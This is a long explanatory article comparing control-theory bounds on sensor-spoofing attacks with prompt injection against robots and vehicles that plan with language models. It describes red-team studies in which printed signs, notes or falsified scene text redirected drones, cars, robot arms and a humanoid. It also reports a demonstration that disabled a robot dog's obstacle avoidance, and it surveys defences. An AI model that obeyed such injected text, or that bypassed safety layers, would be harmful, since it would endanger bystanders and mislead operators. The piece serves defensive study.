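# Can control theory's defences against sensor spoofing limit the harm from one injected instruction to a vehicle or robot?

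## How an instruction becomes motion, and what it means to bound an attack

Control theory is the branch of engineering concerned with machines that measure what they are doing and correct it, such as thermostats, autopilots and cars that keep their lane. Part of the field studies attacks on these machines, usually sensor spoofing, in which someone feeds a sensor false signals so that the machine misjudges its position, speed or surroundings. The best results are proofs that, under stated assumptions, there is a limit to how far such an attacker can push the machine from its intended behaviour.

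Robots and vehicles that plan with language models face a different attack. The model takes in text and writes a plan of action, so an outsider can try to change the plan by supplying words on a sign, in a message or in speech. If the machine's planner treats those words as an order, they are an injected instruction. Security researchers call the attack prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022. Whether the proofs about false sensor data also limit the harm from an injected instruction depends a good deal on where in the machine the data and the instruction enter.

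### From a request to the wheels

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital delivery robot. An operator asks it to carry a package of medicine from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. The planner, which decides what the robot does next, is a language model in this case. It breaks the request into steps: drive to Desk A, pick up the package, drive to Station 101, hand it over. A translator turns each step into calls that the robot's software accepts, and navigation software works out a route through the corridors. The result is the nominal command, which is the motion the plan calls for before any safety check has changed it, such as moving forward at 0.8 metres per second while turning slightly left. The motors carry out the command, and wheel counters, a laser scanner and a camera measure the result. The controller uses their readings to correct the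 steering, and the planner uses them to check whether the step succeeded.

Information is lost when the planner's words are converted into the metres and seconds the controller uses. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, gives the example of "move forward", which is harmless in open space and catastrophic near a cliff. Nobody can judge the command without knowing where the robot is.

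In practice, these layers often run on several computers. In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) model a ground robot connected by radio to a nearby server, which queries a language model in the cloud. They count six places where data crosses a trust boundary: the user's interface, the link to the cloud model, an external camera, outside information services, the radio link, and the point where the robot's own sensors and motors meet the world.

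Sensor spoofing enters mainly at that last point. False satellite signals shift the computed position, injected laser points add obstacles that are not there, and sound at the right frequency corrupts the measured rate of turn. In each case the operator's order arrives intact, but the machine's estimate of its position or surroundings is wrong.

An injected instruction enters further up, by one of two routes that Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) define in *When Prompts Control Robots*. In direct injection, the attacker alters the order before the planner reads it, for instance through a compromised task queue. In indirect injection, the order stays as the operator wrote it, and the attacker leaves text where the robot will come across it, such as a notice on a counter, a label on an appliance or a sign on a wall. Experimenters have redirected drones and a robot car with printed signs alone.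 In the hospital, the camera might read a notice that Station 101 has closed and that all packages should go to Station 103. As Chepuri and Srivastava point out, such a notice may be malicious, genuine or out of date, and the planner has only the text to judge by.

A planner built on a language model cannot be relied on to ignore orders that do not come from the operator. David C (2025) explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database engine can keep commands apart from stored data, but a language model predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far and enforces no boundary between instructions and data. Training and careful labelling make an attack harder, but David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate this weakness completely, and advises designers to limit the system's actions through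 safeguards that do not themselves depend on a language model.

Both attacks can use the camera. A doctored image could make an older vision system misclassify an object. Nagaraja, da Cunha and colleagues model a robot whose software turns the camera picture into a written description of the scene and puts it in the same prompt as the operator's order, so text on a wall can replace the whole plan. They also find that no component between the user's interface and the robot independently checks whether the plan is safe. They analysed only one design, on paper, so their work shows where a check can be missing but not how many real robots lack one.

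### What control engineers mean by safe

Guarantees in control theory describe a machine's state, meaning the numbers needed to predict what it will do next. For the delivery robot, position, heading and speed are enough for most purposes. An actuator, such as a wheel motor or the mechanism that opens a valve, turns a command into a physical change.

A safe set is a collection of states that the machine must never leave, chosen so that some available action always keeps it inside. The second half of the definition does a lot of work. "At least half a metre from the wall" is a bad safe set for a robot, because at half a metre and two metres per second the brakes may come too late. Suppose the brakes reduce speed by *a* metres per second every second. From speed *v* the robot needs *v*²/2*a* metres to stop, so a workable set contains the states in which the distance *d* to the wall is at least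 that much:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/2*a* ≥ 0

With *a* = 1, a robot moving at one metre per second must keep half a metre away, and at two metres per second it must keep two metres away.

A set is invariant if a machine that starts inside it stays inside from then on. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define safety as exactly this property, and trace the test for it to work by Nagumo in the 1940s. For a set with a smooth edge, it is enough to check that *h* is not decreasing whenever the state is on the edge. In the example, a robot on the edge that brakes fully loses distance at rate *v*, while its stopping distance also shrinks at rate *v*. So *h* stays at zero and the robot comes to rest at the wall without going through it. (A sensible designer would add a margin.)

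This calculation does not depend on why the robot is moving, so the braking works equally well whether a software bug, a careless operator or a forged sign sent it towards the wall. Engineers use this in a safety filter, a module that replaces the nominal command with the nearest one that keeps the machine in its safe set. But the filter computes *h* from measured distance and speed, so a false laser reading can defeat it even where a false order cannot. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) keeps the same definition of safety for machines that have only an uncertain estimate of their state.

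In computer science, a Byzantine fault is one in which a component may behave in any way, including sending conflicting information to different recipients. For example, a temperature sensor might report 15 degrees to the heater and 21 to the alarm panel. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals, some of them traitors, who must agree by messenger on a plan of battle.

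### The four parts of a bound

Bounding an attack means specifying what the attacker controls, what the defender still trusts, which quantity has a cap, and how long the cap holds. A claim that leaves out any of these is hard to use or to apply to another kind of attack.

*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) assumes an attacker who can send false readings of any size and pattern, but only from a limited number of sensors. The set of compromised sensors stays the same over time, on the grounds that taking over another one is slow compared with the calculation. The defender trusts the remaining sensors and the equations that describe how the machine moves. If enough sensors are uncompromised, the method recovers the true state exactly, so the bound on the error is zero.

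Most bounds guarantee less. In an example with made-up numbers, a thermostat with a single sensor switches a heater off at 21 degrees, and the room becomes dangerous at 27. An attacker who controls the sensor wants to overheat the room. Reporting a constant 15 degrees would keep the heater running, but a simple alarm would catch this, since a room with the heater on should be getting warmer. The alarm predicts each minute's reading from the previous reading and whether the heater is on, and it sounds when the prediction and the reading differ by more than 0.02 degrees.

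The attacker, who controls one sensor and knows the alarm rule, now has to mount a stealthy attack, a falsification small enough not to trigger the alarm. The attacker can take at most 0.02 degrees off each reading beyond what the alarm predicts, so the hidden error can grow by at most 1.2 degrees an hour. At that rate the room needs at least about five hours to warm from 21 degrees to a dangerous 27, by which time someone should have checked it with another thermometer. To rely on this limit, the defender has to trust the heater switch, the alarm and the model of how the room warms.

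A cruder bound relies on the heater's limited power instead of an alarm. If the heater is too weak to bring the room to 27 degrees on the warmest expected day, even running constantly, then no false reading can make it do so, however long the attack lasts.

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, tested a realistic case in a room-sized water treatment plant. A controller there starts an acid pump when the water's pH reads above 7.05 and stops it when the reading falls below 6.95. Below pH 5, the water damages membranes and pipes. They assumed an attacker with one compromised sensor and complete knowledge of the alarm, and measured how fast that attacker could lower the pH without setting it off. Against an alarm built on their best model of the plant, the attacker needed more than five minutes to get below 5. Against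 alarms built on two weaker models, it took less than three. The attacker eventually got below 5 in every case, so how long a limit on the harm holds matters as much as the limit itself.

Research on injected instructions mostly reports the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the machine or model does what the attacker wanted, rather than a bound. In their experiments with a simulated kitchen robot, Nagaraja and colleagues carefully specify an attacker who can add text to the task or to the robot's observations and knows that a language model does the planning, but cannot alter the program, its hidden instructions or the simulated physics. They then try five styles of injected text and count how often each works. The resulting rates are useful evidence about the texts they tried, but a more persuasive text could succeed more often.

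An attack's duration is also hard to bound. Nagaraja and colleagues' analysis of the ground robot includes the possibility that injected text is stored in the robot's memory, where it can shape later plans even after the attacker has removed the sign.

### Accident, misdirection, stoppage

We still have to choose which quantity to cap. For the medicine robot there are at least three candidates, and a defence can do well on one while failing another. An accident is physical damage, such as the robot running into a patient. Misdirection is movement towards a goal the operator did not authorize, whether or not anyone is hurt, as when the robot takes the package to Station 103 at walking pace without a collision. Stoppage is the robot standing in the corridor with the medicine undelivered.

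Ames and colleagues borrow a distinction from computer science between safety, which requires that "bad" things do not happen, and liveness, which requires that "good" things eventually happen. This separates accidents from stoppages, since a robot that parks forever satisfies any safety requirement that concerns only collisions. Misdirection, in which the robot goes somewhere the operator did not want, is harder to classify. A designer could declare Station 103 to be outside the safe set, and the mathematics would still apply. But the set would have to change with every order, and the filter would need a trustworthy record of each order, which is what the attacker is trying to corrupt.

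These distinctions affect how test results should be read. Chepuri and Srivastava propose measuring physical safety, authorization and useful completion separately, because otherwise a defence can look secure merely by halting the robot. In the kitchen experiments, Nagaraja and colleagues sort runs into four categories by whether the attacker's goal and the user's task each succeeded. In one category, both did. An operator who checked only whether the task was done would count such a run as a success, even if the robot had also put a knife in the microwave.

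### Two arguments, and why they may not transfer

Control theory and related fields offer two main kinds of defence against a false input. The first keeps the machine inside a safe set of states. The untrusted part of the machine can request any motion, but a simpler component blocks those that would take the machine out of the set. The second uses enough independent sources that the accurate ones outvote the false ones. How many false sources it can tolerate depends on the details.

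Neither transfers automatically, because a sensor reading describes a system's physical state, which physics constrains, while an instruction describes what someone wants the system to do. If a valve opens, the water level in the tank should rise, as Urbina and colleagues observe, and if the reading stays flat, the valve, the controller or the sensor has a problem. Similarly, a robot that was at Desk A one second ago cannot be at Station 101 now. But no equation of motion favours Station 101 over Station 103 as a destination. The robot can reach both and both trips look normal, so an alarm like the thermostat's has nothing to compare the order with.

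Instructions also lack a useful measure of size. The thermostat's attacker had to falsify the temperature in steps of 0.02 degrees, and adding up those steps gave the bound. Changing 101 to 103 alters only one character but sends the medicine to the wrong nurse. Limiting how much text the attacker can change would therefore do very little to bound how far the robot can go astray.

Voting has a related difficulty. Lamport and colleagues wanted to ensure that a few traitors could not make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they found this condition hard to formalize and did not try to define a bad plan. Their method guarantees that all the working processors use the same input. If that input comes from a faulty device, the processors will all use the same nonsense, so Lamport and colleagues recommend several separate radars as well as several computers. Three planners that read the same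 forged notice all depend on one source, unlike three thermometers in a room, which each take their own measurement.

The safe-set argument looks more promising, at least against accidents, because a wall's position doesn't depend on who wrote the order. It still requires a safety check the attacker's text cannot influence, accurate measurements of the state, and working brakes. A filter that stops the robot whenever safety is uncertain also makes it easier for an attacker to halt the robot deliberately.

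## Printed signs that redirected drones, a driving model and a robot car

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a printed sign can redirect a vehicle that relies on a vision-language model, a language model that takes in pictures as well as text. The attacker never touches the vehicle or its software, but can put a sign where the camera will see it, for instance on a roof the attacker owns. The attacker can test signs in advance by sending pictures to the same model, and knows the vehicle's task and the model's standing instructions. Burbano and colleagues argue that such details often leak or appear in product documentation. The attacker doesn't know exactly which picture the camera will take, so a single sign has to work from many positions.

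Nothing in this attack falsifies a sensor, since the sign is really there and the camera's picture of it is accurate.

### Three tasks on still pictures

Burbano and colleagues tested attacks on three tasks. In the first, a drone that must land in a city chooses between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the attacker wants it to choose the crowded roof. In the second, a car waits at a crossing while people walk across, and the attacker wants it to drive. In the third, a police drone searches for a missing patrol car, and the attacker wants it to follow a decoy. The drone pictures came from a simulator and the driving pictures from real streets. An attack succeeded if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

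Burbano and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and InternVL2.5, a small model that anyone can download. With GPT-4o, the signs succeeded on 72.8% of the landing pictures and 81.8% of the driving pictures. For tracking, the paper's introduction gives a top figure of 95.5%, but its results tables give 92.0% with GPT-4o and 92.5% with InternVL. Without a sign, GPT-4o never made the attacker's choice in the landing and tracking tasks. The signs worked about as well on pictures that the researchers had held back while designing the signs. On those pictures, the success rates with GPT-4o were 71.4% for landing, 81.9% for driving and 91.0% for tracking.

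The rates without a sign matter more for InternVL, because it often gave the attacker's dangerous answer even without one. On the held-back driving pictures, it gave that answer 33.1% of the time without the sign and 51.3% with it, an increase of about 18 percentage points.

An older kind of attack, which uses a computed pattern of pixels to fool conventional image recognition, did much worse than printed signs. Burbano and colleagues covered part of the landing picture with such a pattern and tested it on another model, LLaVA. The attack succeeded 10% of the time when the pattern was large enough to hide most of the landing area, and 40% of the time when it filled 64% of the picture. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that limiting how much of the picture an attacker can alter would do little against legible words.

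### A simulated flight and a real car

In one simulator experiment, the drone approached two neighbouring roofs, one clear and one covered in debris. It always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but when a sign was placed on the other roof, it landed among the debris in 92% of runs, even though its height, its viewing angle and the light varied. This is the study's only rate based on where a vehicle ended up. Burbano and colleagues describe no separate check of the roof before touchdown.

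They also printed signs for a small robot car. They put a second car directly in front of it, so the right command was to stop, and placed a sign on or beside the second car. The table gives the share of cases in which each model's command was to proceed.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the car ahead | Sign to the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

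Burbano and colleagues attribute a similar difference in the earlier tasks to GPT-4o being better at reading text, so InternVL's lower rates may have little to do with better judgement. If that explanation is right, a model can become easier to attack as it improves.

Burbano and colleagues define success on the car as driving forward into the obstacle, but these percentages come from the model's answers to photographs, not from counting collisions. They took the photographs from the car's position, varying the obstacle, the sign and the lighting. *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, a news article from the researchers' university, UC Santa Cruz, describes the car also driving itself through the corridors of an engineering building, where the printed signs overrode its navigation.

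In explaining one of its answers, GPT-4o described the car ahead, read the sign on it, and stated that the vehicle could collide with walls or objects if it turned wrongly or moved forward. It then used the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe and told the car to proceed. Similarly, for one of the street pictures, the driving system still identified the pedestrians and traffic signals but chose a turn that would have taken the car through the people crossing.

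So the model had the information it needed, and correcting its sensor readings would not have helped. A safety filter that acted on the measured distance to the obstacle might have helped, but Burbano and colleagues do not describe one between the model's command and the motors.

### A sorting arm and three defences

*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues) describes a much larger test from August 2026, in which a robot arm has to sort plastic fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. The researchers wrote and printed 20 hostile notes and one harmless, friendly greeting. They laid each in turn on the table and photographed three arrangements of the table from above. Three models received each photograph with one of three versions of the operator's order, and returned a plan. The researchers ran each of the 567 combinations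 ten times, for a total of 5,670 trials.

GPT-4o chose what the note's author wanted in 27.0% of attack trials, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4% and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0%. The greeting never had this effect.

These averages depend heavily on the choice of notes. Five of the 20 never worked on any model, while one averaged 80% across all three. A real attacker would use that one, so its success rate is a better measure of the risk than the mean of all 20. More detailed orders from the operator didn't help, since GPT-4o and Gemini followed the notes most often (31.8% and 41.2%) when the order spelled out the whole sorting rule.

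Each model also had to explain its choice, and 99.9% of the explanations for successful attacks mentioned the note. This lets Samarakoon and colleagues split the success rate into two factors, how often a model mentions the note and how often it complies when it does:

- GPT-4o: 35.1% × 76.7% ≈ 27%
- Gemini: 52.1% × 56.4% ≈ 29%
- Qwen: 24.2% × 20.7% ≈ 5%

Qwen's advantage over GPT-4o therefore comes mostly from declining to follow notes it has read. However, the models had to state their choice before explaining it, so some explanations may be after-the-fact justifications.

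Samarakoon and colleagues then tried three simple defences. They added a line to the model's instructions telling it to ignore text in the scene. They sent each plan back to the same model in a fresh query, asking it to check the plan against the order and correct it if necessary. They also used software to find and paint over text in the photograph before sending it to the model.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B | Main cost |
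|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% | |
| Instruction to ignore text | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | Labels become unusable if the model complies |
| Second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% | Another query for every plan |
| Painting over text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | The robot cannot read labels at all |

None of the defences made the models worse at sorting, but sorting plastic fruit doesn't require reading. Samarakoon and colleagues list warehouse shelves, food packaging and medicine labels as cases where reading is necessary. With text suppressed, the hospital robot would struggle to find Station 101 if it relies on the sign on the door. Burbano and colleagues object to suppressing text on similar grounds, because self-driving cars already struggle with road workers who hold up signs. They also doubt that authenticating instructions would work on a public street.

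The remaining failures are also concentrated. GPT-4o's rate was only 6.7%, but when the operator's order spelled out the sorting rule, two of the notes still worked every time despite the added instruction.

Using software to paint over text in the image comes closest to a guarantee, because words that never reach the model cannot change its plan. This depends on the software finding all the words. It prevented every attack in 5,400 attempts, but those used clearly printed notes in one standard position. Handwriting, or a sign at an awkward angle, would be a harder test. Burbano and colleagues suggest adapting existing provable defences against doctored image patches, which might give an actual bound, but they leave this to future work.

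### From a plan to a movement

Samarakoon and colleagues scored the sorting arm's plans without moving the arm, so there were no motors for a safety layer to protect. At worst, a successful attack produced a plan that assigned an apple to the wrong basket.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, show how much it matters to follow a plan through to its result. They tested three models released in 2026 in three simulated environments, and counted separately how often the plan adopted the attacker's goal and how often the simulated world ended up as the attacker wanted. The attacker falsifies a few entries, such as an object's location, in the written description of the surroundings that the planner uses. This attack falls between sensor spoofing and an injected instruction, because it gives the planner false information about the world but does so through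 text.

| Model | Plan adopted the attacker's goal | Goal achieved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.1% | 45.8% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 97.0% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 79.1% | 46.4% |

Judging by plans alone would roughly double the apparent effect of the attack for two of the three models. No safety layer blocked the plans that were not carried out. Liu and colleagues attribute those failures to objects out of reach, actions whose preconditions did not hold, and poor plans. The robots also did ordinary tasks poorly. In one environment, DeepSeek's planner completed only 25% of its tasks without an attack. The attack rates cover only tasks that the robot could complete when not under attack. The gap between plans and actions is not reassuring, because a more competent robot would presumably carry out more of the attacker's plans.

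Even in a newer model, resistance to injected commands in one setting evidently doesn't carry over to another. In a simulated household, plainly worded commands inserted into the description achieved the attacker's goal only 6.7% of the time against GPT-5.6-luna, while false facts did so 34.3% of the time. But in a simulated manipulation task, plain commands changed 81% of the same model's plans and achieved the attacker's goal in 26% of cases.

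Liu and colleagues also tried their attack once on a real humanoid robot, which had been told to walk a set route and return to its starting point. After they altered the description of its surroundings, it left the route partway round and walked towards a computer. The robot was misdirected, but there was no accident. The planner had no camera pictures, so the researchers wrote the description by hand. The experiment therefore shows that false text can redirect a real robot, but not how an outsider would insert that text.

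Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, judged each attack by the command sent to the wheels. A simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot, had to go to zone A, and an attack succeeded if the robot set off for zone B. Dorzhiev ran three injected texts 100 times each on five models. A model with 70 billion parameters and one with about 4 billion both followed all three texts every time. Two models of intermediate size always resisted one of the texts and always followed the other two. Size didn't predict which models resisted, but the models were also trained differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

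For the remaining model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the measured success rate depended on the number of runs and how timeouts were counted. One of the texts appeared to succeed every time in a sample of five runs, but over 100 runs it succeeded 61 times. Dorzhiev counted 15 of those 100 runs as failed attacks because the model's server took too long to answer. Excluding them raises the rate to 72%, so part of the model's apparent robustness was due to slow server responses.

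Dorzhiev put a filter in front of the model to detect suspicious text. It stopped every attack of the kinds it was built for, but let through 58 of 570 attempts with disguised text, all using two of the 19 disguises. It raised no false alarms on 20 ordinary orders, but it blocks any message that mentions both zones, so it would also block a genuine change of destination.

This filter checks words, not motion. Once a message is through, the software converts the model's answer directly into a wheel speed. False laser readings bypassed the filter because another program turned them into a description of the surroundings and added it to the model's instructions. They produced the attacker's chosen movement in all 90 runs. Dorzhiev acknowledges that an attacker with that much access could command the wheels directly, but the result shows that the model did not check the readings against anything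 else.

All of these rates assume that the hostile text has already reached the planner. They don't measure how often a working robot would meet such text, how far it would travel before somebody noticed, or how badly anyone would be hurt. A carrot in the wrong basket and a car told to drive at pedestrians each count as one success. The rates also depend on how hard the attacker tries. On the landing pictures, signs from a quicker version of Burbano and colleagues' search succeeded 25.5% of the time with GPT-4o, compared with 72.8% for the full search, and a still more thorough search might succeed even more often.

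### Robots already on sale

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 demonstrated attacks on the Unitree Go2, a commercially available four-legged robot. Antipov (2026) describes the talk in a Russian news report, *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*. BT6 ran the robot with two versions of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER model and attacked it only through its built-in camera and microphone, without breaking into its controller or changing its software. Speech near the robot or material in front of its camera could make it behave more aggressively. According to the headline, the robot attacked a person, but Antipov describes only a marked change in behaviour and reports no success rates or injuries.

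The Go2 has obstacle avoidance, the sort of layer the laboratory tests lacked. But according to Antipov, BT6 found a command in the robot's software that turns this avoidance off, and concluded that an attacker could disable object detection too.

An attack on a Unitree humanoid robot went further. According to the abstract of *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at CCC's hacker congress in December 2025, a single spoken or typed sentence to the AI agent opened the way to full control of the robot's computer. The attacker would then also control any safety filter running on that computer.

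## A drone that stays inside its fence while some of its sensors lie

In most of the experiments with printed signs, the researchers describe no check on the planner's commands before they reached the motors. Control engineers have designed such a check for drones and proved that it works even while an attacker controls some of the sensors. In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) use it to keep a drone inside a geofence, a boundary set in software. Their filter works out every position and speed the drone could have, given that some readings may be false, and allows only commands that would be safe in all of those cases.

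It is unusual for a safety filter to tolerate false sensor readings. According to *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026), most safety filters assume perfect knowledge of the machine's state, which real machines rarely have.

### Finding the false sensor

Suppose a drone flies along a straight line with three position sensors, and an attacker controls at most one of them. If the sensors read 90, 90 and 98 metres, the drone is at 90. Without measurement noise, the uncompromised sensors always agree, so a majority vote gives the exact position, as Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) observe in *Secure State Estimation*. The attacker cannot change this result by choosing a different false reading.

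If there are only two sensors, and they read 90 and 98, the disagreement shows that one is false but not which. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2014) shows that, in general, once an attacker controls half the sensors or more, nobody can be sure of recovering the state, because several different states can produce the same readings.

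Engineers call a system observable if its sensor readings over some period determine its state. A system is *k*-sparse observable if it stays observable after any *k* sensors are removed. When an attacker may control up to *s* sensors, the defender can always recover the true state exactly if and only if the system is 2*s*-sparse observable. Three position sensors are enough for *s* = 1, because any one of them still gives the position after the other two are removed, but two are not enough, because removing both leaves no readings.

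A system needs 2*s* spare sensors to withstand *s* false ones. Mishra and colleagues explain why with a system of five sensors, any two of which are enough to determine the state, and an attacker who controls two. Suppose two states, A and B, would give the same reading on sensor 1 and different readings on the other four. If sensors 2 and 3 give the readings expected in state A, while sensors 4 and 5 give those expected in state B, the system could be in state A with sensors 4 and 5 false, or in state B with sensors 2 and 3 false. Both explanations involve exactly two false sensors, so the defender cannot tell which is correct. Such ties are impossible only if the sensors left after removing any four can determine the state, which here means that every sensor would have to be enough by itself.

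The sensors don't have to be of the same kind. A series of position readings also gives the drone's speed, so a position sensor can expose a spoofed speed sensor. But speed readings don't show where the drone started, so even two unspoofed speed sensors can't settle whether a position reading of 90 or 98 metres is correct. The designer therefore has to check what each combination of sensors can determine, not just count them.

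Real sensors are also noisy, so even uncompromised ones disagree slightly, and an attacker can hide a small falsification in the noise (a stealthy attack). Mishra and colleagues therefore test groups of sensors over a long period. They estimate the state from each group and accept the group only if its readings stay as close to the estimate as ordinary noise would allow. With enough readings, the average error is almost certain to be only slightly worse than if the defender had known which sensors were compromised and had to rely on the least informative uncompromised group. No method can guarantee better, because an attacker can always make the compromised sensors report zero, which gives the defender no information.

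All of this depends on the cap on the number of false sensors. In their survey *Sparsity in control problems*, Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026) call it the only practical assumption, because attackers deliberately make their false readings unpredictable. They justify the cap by arguing that attackers have limited resources and that such systems are spread over a large area. That argument is good for a power grid but weaker for a drone half a metre across, where one false satellite signal may reach every satellite receiver on board.

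### Keeping every possibility on the list

Many machines have fewer sensors than exact recovery requires. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) shows that half the required redundancy, which makes the system *s*-sparse observable, is enough to narrow the readings to a finite list of plausible states that always includes the true one. With less redundancy, the list can be infinite and some attacks are undetectable.

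The example is a simulated vehicle that moves in a plane. It has eight sensors, two for each position coordinate and two for each component of its velocity. The attacker controls three of them and replaces their readings with ones from an invented journey. The defender looks for states that match at least five of the eight sensors, and finds four. One is the true state and the other three mix true and invented values. The attacker controls neither sensor for the vehicle's sideways speed, so all four states have the correct value for it, but the defender cannot tell from the readings which state is the true one.

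When compromised sensors can outnumber uncompromised ones for some part of the state, the most common value may be the attacker's, as Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*. The safe course is to keep all the candidate values rather than pick the most common one.

Building the list takes time because the computer has to try every group of sensors that might be the correct ones. With eight sensors, there are 8 groups if one is possibly false and 56 if three are. With 20 sensors and five possibly false, there are 15,504. The problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Tan and colleagues therefore also designed a filter that skips the list and calculates a limit on the command directly from the readings. It runs faster but can be more cautious than necessary.

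### From a list of states to one command

The filter also needs a rule for how quickly the drone may approach the fence. Let *h* be the distance left before the fence, so that *h* is zero at the fence and negative beyond it. The control barrier condition, for a controller that acts in steps, is

*h*(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × *h*(current state)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. In words, each step may use up at most a fraction γ of the remaining distance. A drone that starts inside the fence therefore stays inside, because some of the distance is always left. If the drone starts outside, the same condition makes it come back, since the overshoot has to shrink at every step. The function *h* is a control barrier function if, in every state, at least one command satisfies the condition.

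In the drone tests, Tan and colleagues used steps of a twentieth of a second. At each step the filter does the following:

1. It takes the recent readings and commands, and goes through every group of sensors that could be the honest ones.
2. For each group, it finds the state that fits the readings best. If even this state fits worse than sensor noise could explain, it discards the group.
3. It uses the drone's equations of motion to carry each remaining state forward to the present.
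4. It writes down the control barrier condition for each of these states, with a margin for noise.
5. Among the commands that satisfy all the conditions at once, it picks the one nearest to the nominal command.

In this made-up example, the fence is at 100 metres, one sensor reads 90 and the other 98, and at most one of them is false. γ is 0.2, and each command sets how far the drone should move in the next one-second step. The planner outputs a command to move 5 metres forward.

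If the drone is at 90 metres, it has 10 metres left and may advance 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 metres. If it is at 98 metres, it has 2 metres left and may advance 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 metres. An advance of 0.4 metres is acceptable in both cases, so the filter sends that command to the motors. The planner's original command to advance 5 metres would have taken a drone at 98 metres 3 metres past the fence. A command to move back 5 metres would have met both conditions, and the filter would have passed it unchanged.

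If noise can make an unspoofed sensor's reading wrong by half a metre, the drone might be at 98.5 metres, and the permitted advance falls to 0.3 metres.

Now suppose the drone is really at 90 and the false sensor keeps reading 8 metres too high. Both candidates move forward together, so the permitted advances are 0.4 metres, then 0.32, then 0.256, and never add up to more than 2. The drone therefore cannot get past 92. The attacker can't push it through the fence but does keep it out of the last 8 metres of its airspace.

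### In simulation and in the air

Tan and colleagues first tested the secure filter on a simulated drone running real autopilot software. The drone flew repeatedly between the corners of a square, 30 centimetres inside the fence. They repeated the test with a real quadcopter in a smaller square, 20 centimetres inside the fence. Both tests began with an ordinary safety filter, which assumes the sensor readings are correct. The researchers then falsified one of two signals for the drone's position along one axis, and switched on the secure filter while the attack continued.

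The table gives the results of the middle phase, with only the ordinary filter running.

| False position signal | Simulated drone | Real drone |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck at one value | Left the fence | Left the fence |
| Random noise added | Stayed inside | Stayed inside |
| Scaled down to a fifth or a quarter | Left the fence | Left the fence |
| Shifted by a constant | Stayed inside (0.5 m shift) | Left the fence (1.5 m shift) |

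With the secure filter on, the drone came back inside the fence whenever it had left, and resumed its circuit. The only visible drawback came when a reading on the real drone was shifted by 1.5 metres, and the drone kept further from the fence on one side. The fence example suggests this happened because a constant shift is consistent with the drone's motion, so the filter has to keep it on the list. The filter can discard a reading stuck at one value, because that soon contradicts the motion.

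The tests were easier than a real attack. The drone carried two flight controllers with separate satellite receivers, but in the reported flights the second set of signals was an exact copy of the first, and the attack was simulated by software that altered one number on its way to the filter, without spoofing a physical sensor. Two real receivers would each have their own noise. A false satellite signal might also corrupt both of them at once, along with the speeds calculated from them, while the filter's guarantee in these tests covered one false signal out of eight. Tan and colleagues leave independent sensors and physical attacks to future work.

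### When no command is safe in every case

The theorem behind the filter guarantees that the drone stays in its safe set if a permitted command exists at every step. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is hard to check in advance, and that under some attacks every available command carries a risk.

The fence example shows this if we add a second fence at 0 metres and the sensors read 2 and 105 metres. If the drone is at 105, it is already outside, and the condition requires it to move back by at least 1 metre. If it is at 2, the condition allows it to move back by at most 0.4 metres, so no command satisfies the condition for both positions.

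In the drone tests, the filter commanded zero velocity whenever this happened. This is sensible for a quadcopter, which can hover, but the theorem does not cover this fallback. A moving drone needs some distance to stop, a fixed-wing aeroplane cannot stop in the air, and a drone that really is at 105 metres would hover outside the fence.

In *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) extend the method to vehicles with nonlinear equations of motion. They prove that a permitted command always exists if there are enough sensors for 2*s*-sparse observability and the model of the motion is exact, because the list then contains only the true state, and a control barrier function by definition allows some command in each individual state. When the model is only approximate, they again have to assume that a permitted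 command exists.

Another option is to define the safe set using only quantities that the attacker cannot make uncertain. In the 2024 paper's example of a vehicle with eight sensors, an attacker who controls only one sensor can create doubt about the vehicle's position but not its speed. A speed limit can therefore be guaranteed against every such attack before the vehicle sets off. There is no such guarantee that the vehicle will stay inside a fence, because whether a permitted command exists depends on the readings that arrive along the way.

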